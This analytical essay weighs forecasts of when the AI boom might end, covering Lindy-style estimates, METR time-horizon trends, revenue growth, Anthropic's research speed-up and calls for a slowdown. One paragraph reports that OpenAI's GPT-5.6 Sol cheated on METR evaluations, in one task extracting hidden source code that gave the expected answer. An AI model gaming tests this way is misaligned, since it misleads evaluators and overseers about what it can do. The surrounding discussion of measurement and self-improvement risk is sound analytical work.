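Alexander's "on average" doesn't fit his 22% chance that the boom ends within two years. The rule that gives 22% implies a median of seven more years and an infinite mean. If the mean is seven more years, the exponent *a* in the Pareto distribution is 2. The chance of an end within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median is 2.9 more years.

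No evidence supports either exponent. Alexander says he is assuming a Pareto distribution and doesn't know what that would mean for AI. Nobody has shown that the lifetimes of growth trends follow a Pareto distribution.

The start date affects the forecast as much as the exponent does. In the table, all the start dates except 2019 come from his list of landmarks, and the ages are for 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age | Median remaining life | Chance of an end within two years |
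|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 16 years | 11% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 9 years | 18% |
| Scaling, 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 4 years | 33% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander's statement of the law favours counting from a late date, because he says the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since it last changed shape. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. If the trend last changed shape in 2024, the law gives an even chance that it will change again within two years.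 That change could be another speed-up, so the chance of flattening in that time is below 50%.

We also know more about the AI boom than its age. Alexander reports that forecasters who study the details expect developers to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. Suppose that means five at most. If we keep Gott's prior for a trend that began in 2019 but rule out a boom that lasts beyond that, the chance of an end within two years rises from 22% to 53%. But the same forecasters think developers can build enough data centres for the next few years, which makes an early end less likely. A forecast that used both pieces of information would depend very little on the boom's age.

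Instead of either side's argument, one reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted a careful comparison with the many failed predictions of the past and an argument that AI forecasters don't share the earlier forecasters' blind spots. Another replied that AI, unlike fusion power, has passed a series of clear milestones. A record of other technologies that passed early milestones would help in judging this reply, if it included the ones that stalled.

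### A curve that flattened too early

Alexander's main example of a premature sigmoid is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania. It reanalysed data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

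Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts slowing down, fell on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the fitted curve allowed only one more doubling after that date.

They posted the paper on 9 February 2026. In January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher. METR then put Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, at about 12 hours. The old exponential, which doubled every seven months, would have taken about nine months to produce that increase, so it was also too slow. On 14 January, the researcher had published forecasts for all of 2026, and found them much too conservative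 within weeks.

The sigmoid went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself, while METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. Without the logarithm, a 50% error on a 150-minute horizon counts over 20,000 times as much as a 50% error on a one-minute horizon, so a few recent models determined almost the whole curve. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues had chosen the sigmoid to minimise that error on the same 15 models. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

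Alexander is a little hard on them. They said they only wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to produce a rigorous one, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They also proposed a second model, in which a system's ability is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own sigmoid. That model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's until July, so results from the spring couldn't refute it.

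The second model predicts a plateau unless there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues leave it to others to estimate how likely that is. Alexander's method would give a median wait of two years for such a breakthrough, because reasoning models are two years old. A later version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still placed the inflection point in the past and also called for better ways to evaluate forecasts.

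The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* made a more useful kind of argument for a slowdown, because it gave a reason and a rough date. It estimated in February 2026 that time horizons were growing tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can increase a small part of its budget much faster than the whole, so growth should slow as that part becomes large.

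### Have time horizons kept growing?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. The slowdown that the LessWrong post predicted hadn't arrived, though the prediction's deadline is the end of 2027.

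This counts against the Pennsylvania sigmoid but barely changes the age-based estimate, because Lindy's law already implied a 93% chance that the trend would survive the six months after Alexander's post. Now that it has, the chance that it ends within the next two years falls from 22% to 21%.

A couple more years of the trend would matter a great deal. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. Under the default, the trend has an 82% chance of lasting that long, or 67% if *a* is 2. A model with that time horizon might still be unable to do a year of somebody's actual job.

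Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier for developers to train models on them. METR's update also included some work that depends more on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The boom in checkable tasks could therefore continue for years without a similar boom in research that can't be checked automatically.

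The measurements have also become harder to trust as models improve. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes overstates the time horizon, but counting them as failures may understate it if the model could have done the work honestly. METR also needs tasks long enough that the best models fail them, and its November update added some far longer than those in the original set.

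Even a perfect measurement of AI time horizons wouldn't show whether progress is exponential. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but they found that tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

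Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rises in nearly a straight line, while time horizons grow exponentially. The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. A common rule of thumb is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate, so linear growth in the index is exponential growth in the time horizon. Anyone forecasting the end of the trend therefore has to choose a scale first.

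Revenue is easier to define, and it pays for more computing power. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This acceleration could have happened without any single company speeding up. OpenAI was growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose.

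Tenfold annual growth can't last long for a large company. A company with revenue of $10 billion would reach $10 trillion, about a twelfth of present world output, in three years. The revenue trend can therefore continue for only a few years, however long it has already lasted. It could slow well before AI systems stop improving.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems are already making AI research much faster, the boom's past is a poor guide to its future pace. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure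 were 1.3 times or three times.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods of analysis gave a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times. With models from all developers included, the speed-up was 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

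We can put the range into the earlier equation for runaway growth to see how much it matters. This calculation, which isn't METR's, assumes that time horizons doubled about four times between the middle of the earlier period and the middle of the later one, that they now double every 3.6 months, and that better AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Measured speed-up | Implied *b* | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
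|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.03 | about 13 years |
| 1.4 times | 0.12 | 3.6 years |
| 1.9 times | 0.23 | 1.9 years |
| 2.9 times | 0.38 | 1.1 years |

The last assumption is the weakest. Companies have also been adding money, people and chips, and if those caused part of the speed-up, *b* is smaller and the dates are later. If the speed-up was a single jump, *b* could be zero. The table shows why some readers of METR's report concluded that very little time was left, but it also shows that the data can rule out few possibilities.

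METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It also saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself, less than a year away. He also points out that the case for a real speed-up relies on unreleased models. From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace.

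According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the measured pace of model improvement was only about twice as fast. Either the staff are overestimating, or something other than their own work now limits the pace. If the second is true, making researchers still more productive might not help much.

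Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to achieve it (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

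Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. In August the company said AI had sped up its research a good deal but hadn't yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

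If the boom means change at the present rate, a feedback loop that speeds up progress raises the chance that the boom ends within two years above Alexander's 22%. If the boom means any period of fast progress, the same feedback loop makes a slowdown in the next two years less likely.

### Results from everyday research

The author Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks forecasters are relying on benchmarks when better data now exist. OpenAI and Google have both published how often AI systems succeed at real tasks inside the companies. Naam calculates from these data that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

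This 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at a doubling every 3.6 months, everyday work would be only a year and a half behind. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sounds more encouraging. Between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These four figures are enough for a rough check on Naam if we use METR's S-shaped relation between task length and success.

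| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row could easily be wrong because it requires extrapolating far below two hours, but it shows how both accounts can be right. The agents became much better at long tasks they would usually have failed in March, while the length of task they could reliably finish barely changed. Better performance on long tasks helps a researcher who can check the results and try again, but an AI system working unsupervised needs to finish longer tasks reliably.

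OpenAI's agents are also uneven, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. OpenAI says people are still central to its research. This weakens the case for a feedback loop that will soon run without people, but it gives little reason to expect AI progress to stop.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. They leave open how much of the acceleration AI caused. If they are right, the boom's length depends more on how long investors will pay for those inputs, and the boom's age, counted from 2019, is only weak evidence about that.

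### Stopping on purpose

People could also decide to slow the boom. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR was still at Anthropic at the time, and in October it found the company's models improving at about twice their earlier pace. Six weeks is too short to judge whether the call will have any effect.

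OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* was the first model released outside the company to meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The cancellation therefore delayed the boom by weeks at most.

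The 22% estimate already covers every kind of end, including a deliberate slowdown, so adding the full chance of a slowdown would count it twice. The right adjustment depends on whether a slowdown is more likely now than it was earlier in the boom. It probably is, because several leading companies now say they want one. Lindy's law also assumes that a trend becomes less likely to end in any given year the longer it has lasted. But if people stop the boom because AI is becoming dangerous, the yearly chance of it ending may rise as the models improve.

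An agreement to slow down would need some way to measure the pace. In late November, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had improved over time. It proposed that other companies do the same and use the measure for pacing, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. These figures would also help forecasters check whether companies were slowing down, which is hard to tell from public models. If companies kept improving their models but stopped releasing the best ones, METR's public chart would flatten even though progress had continued.
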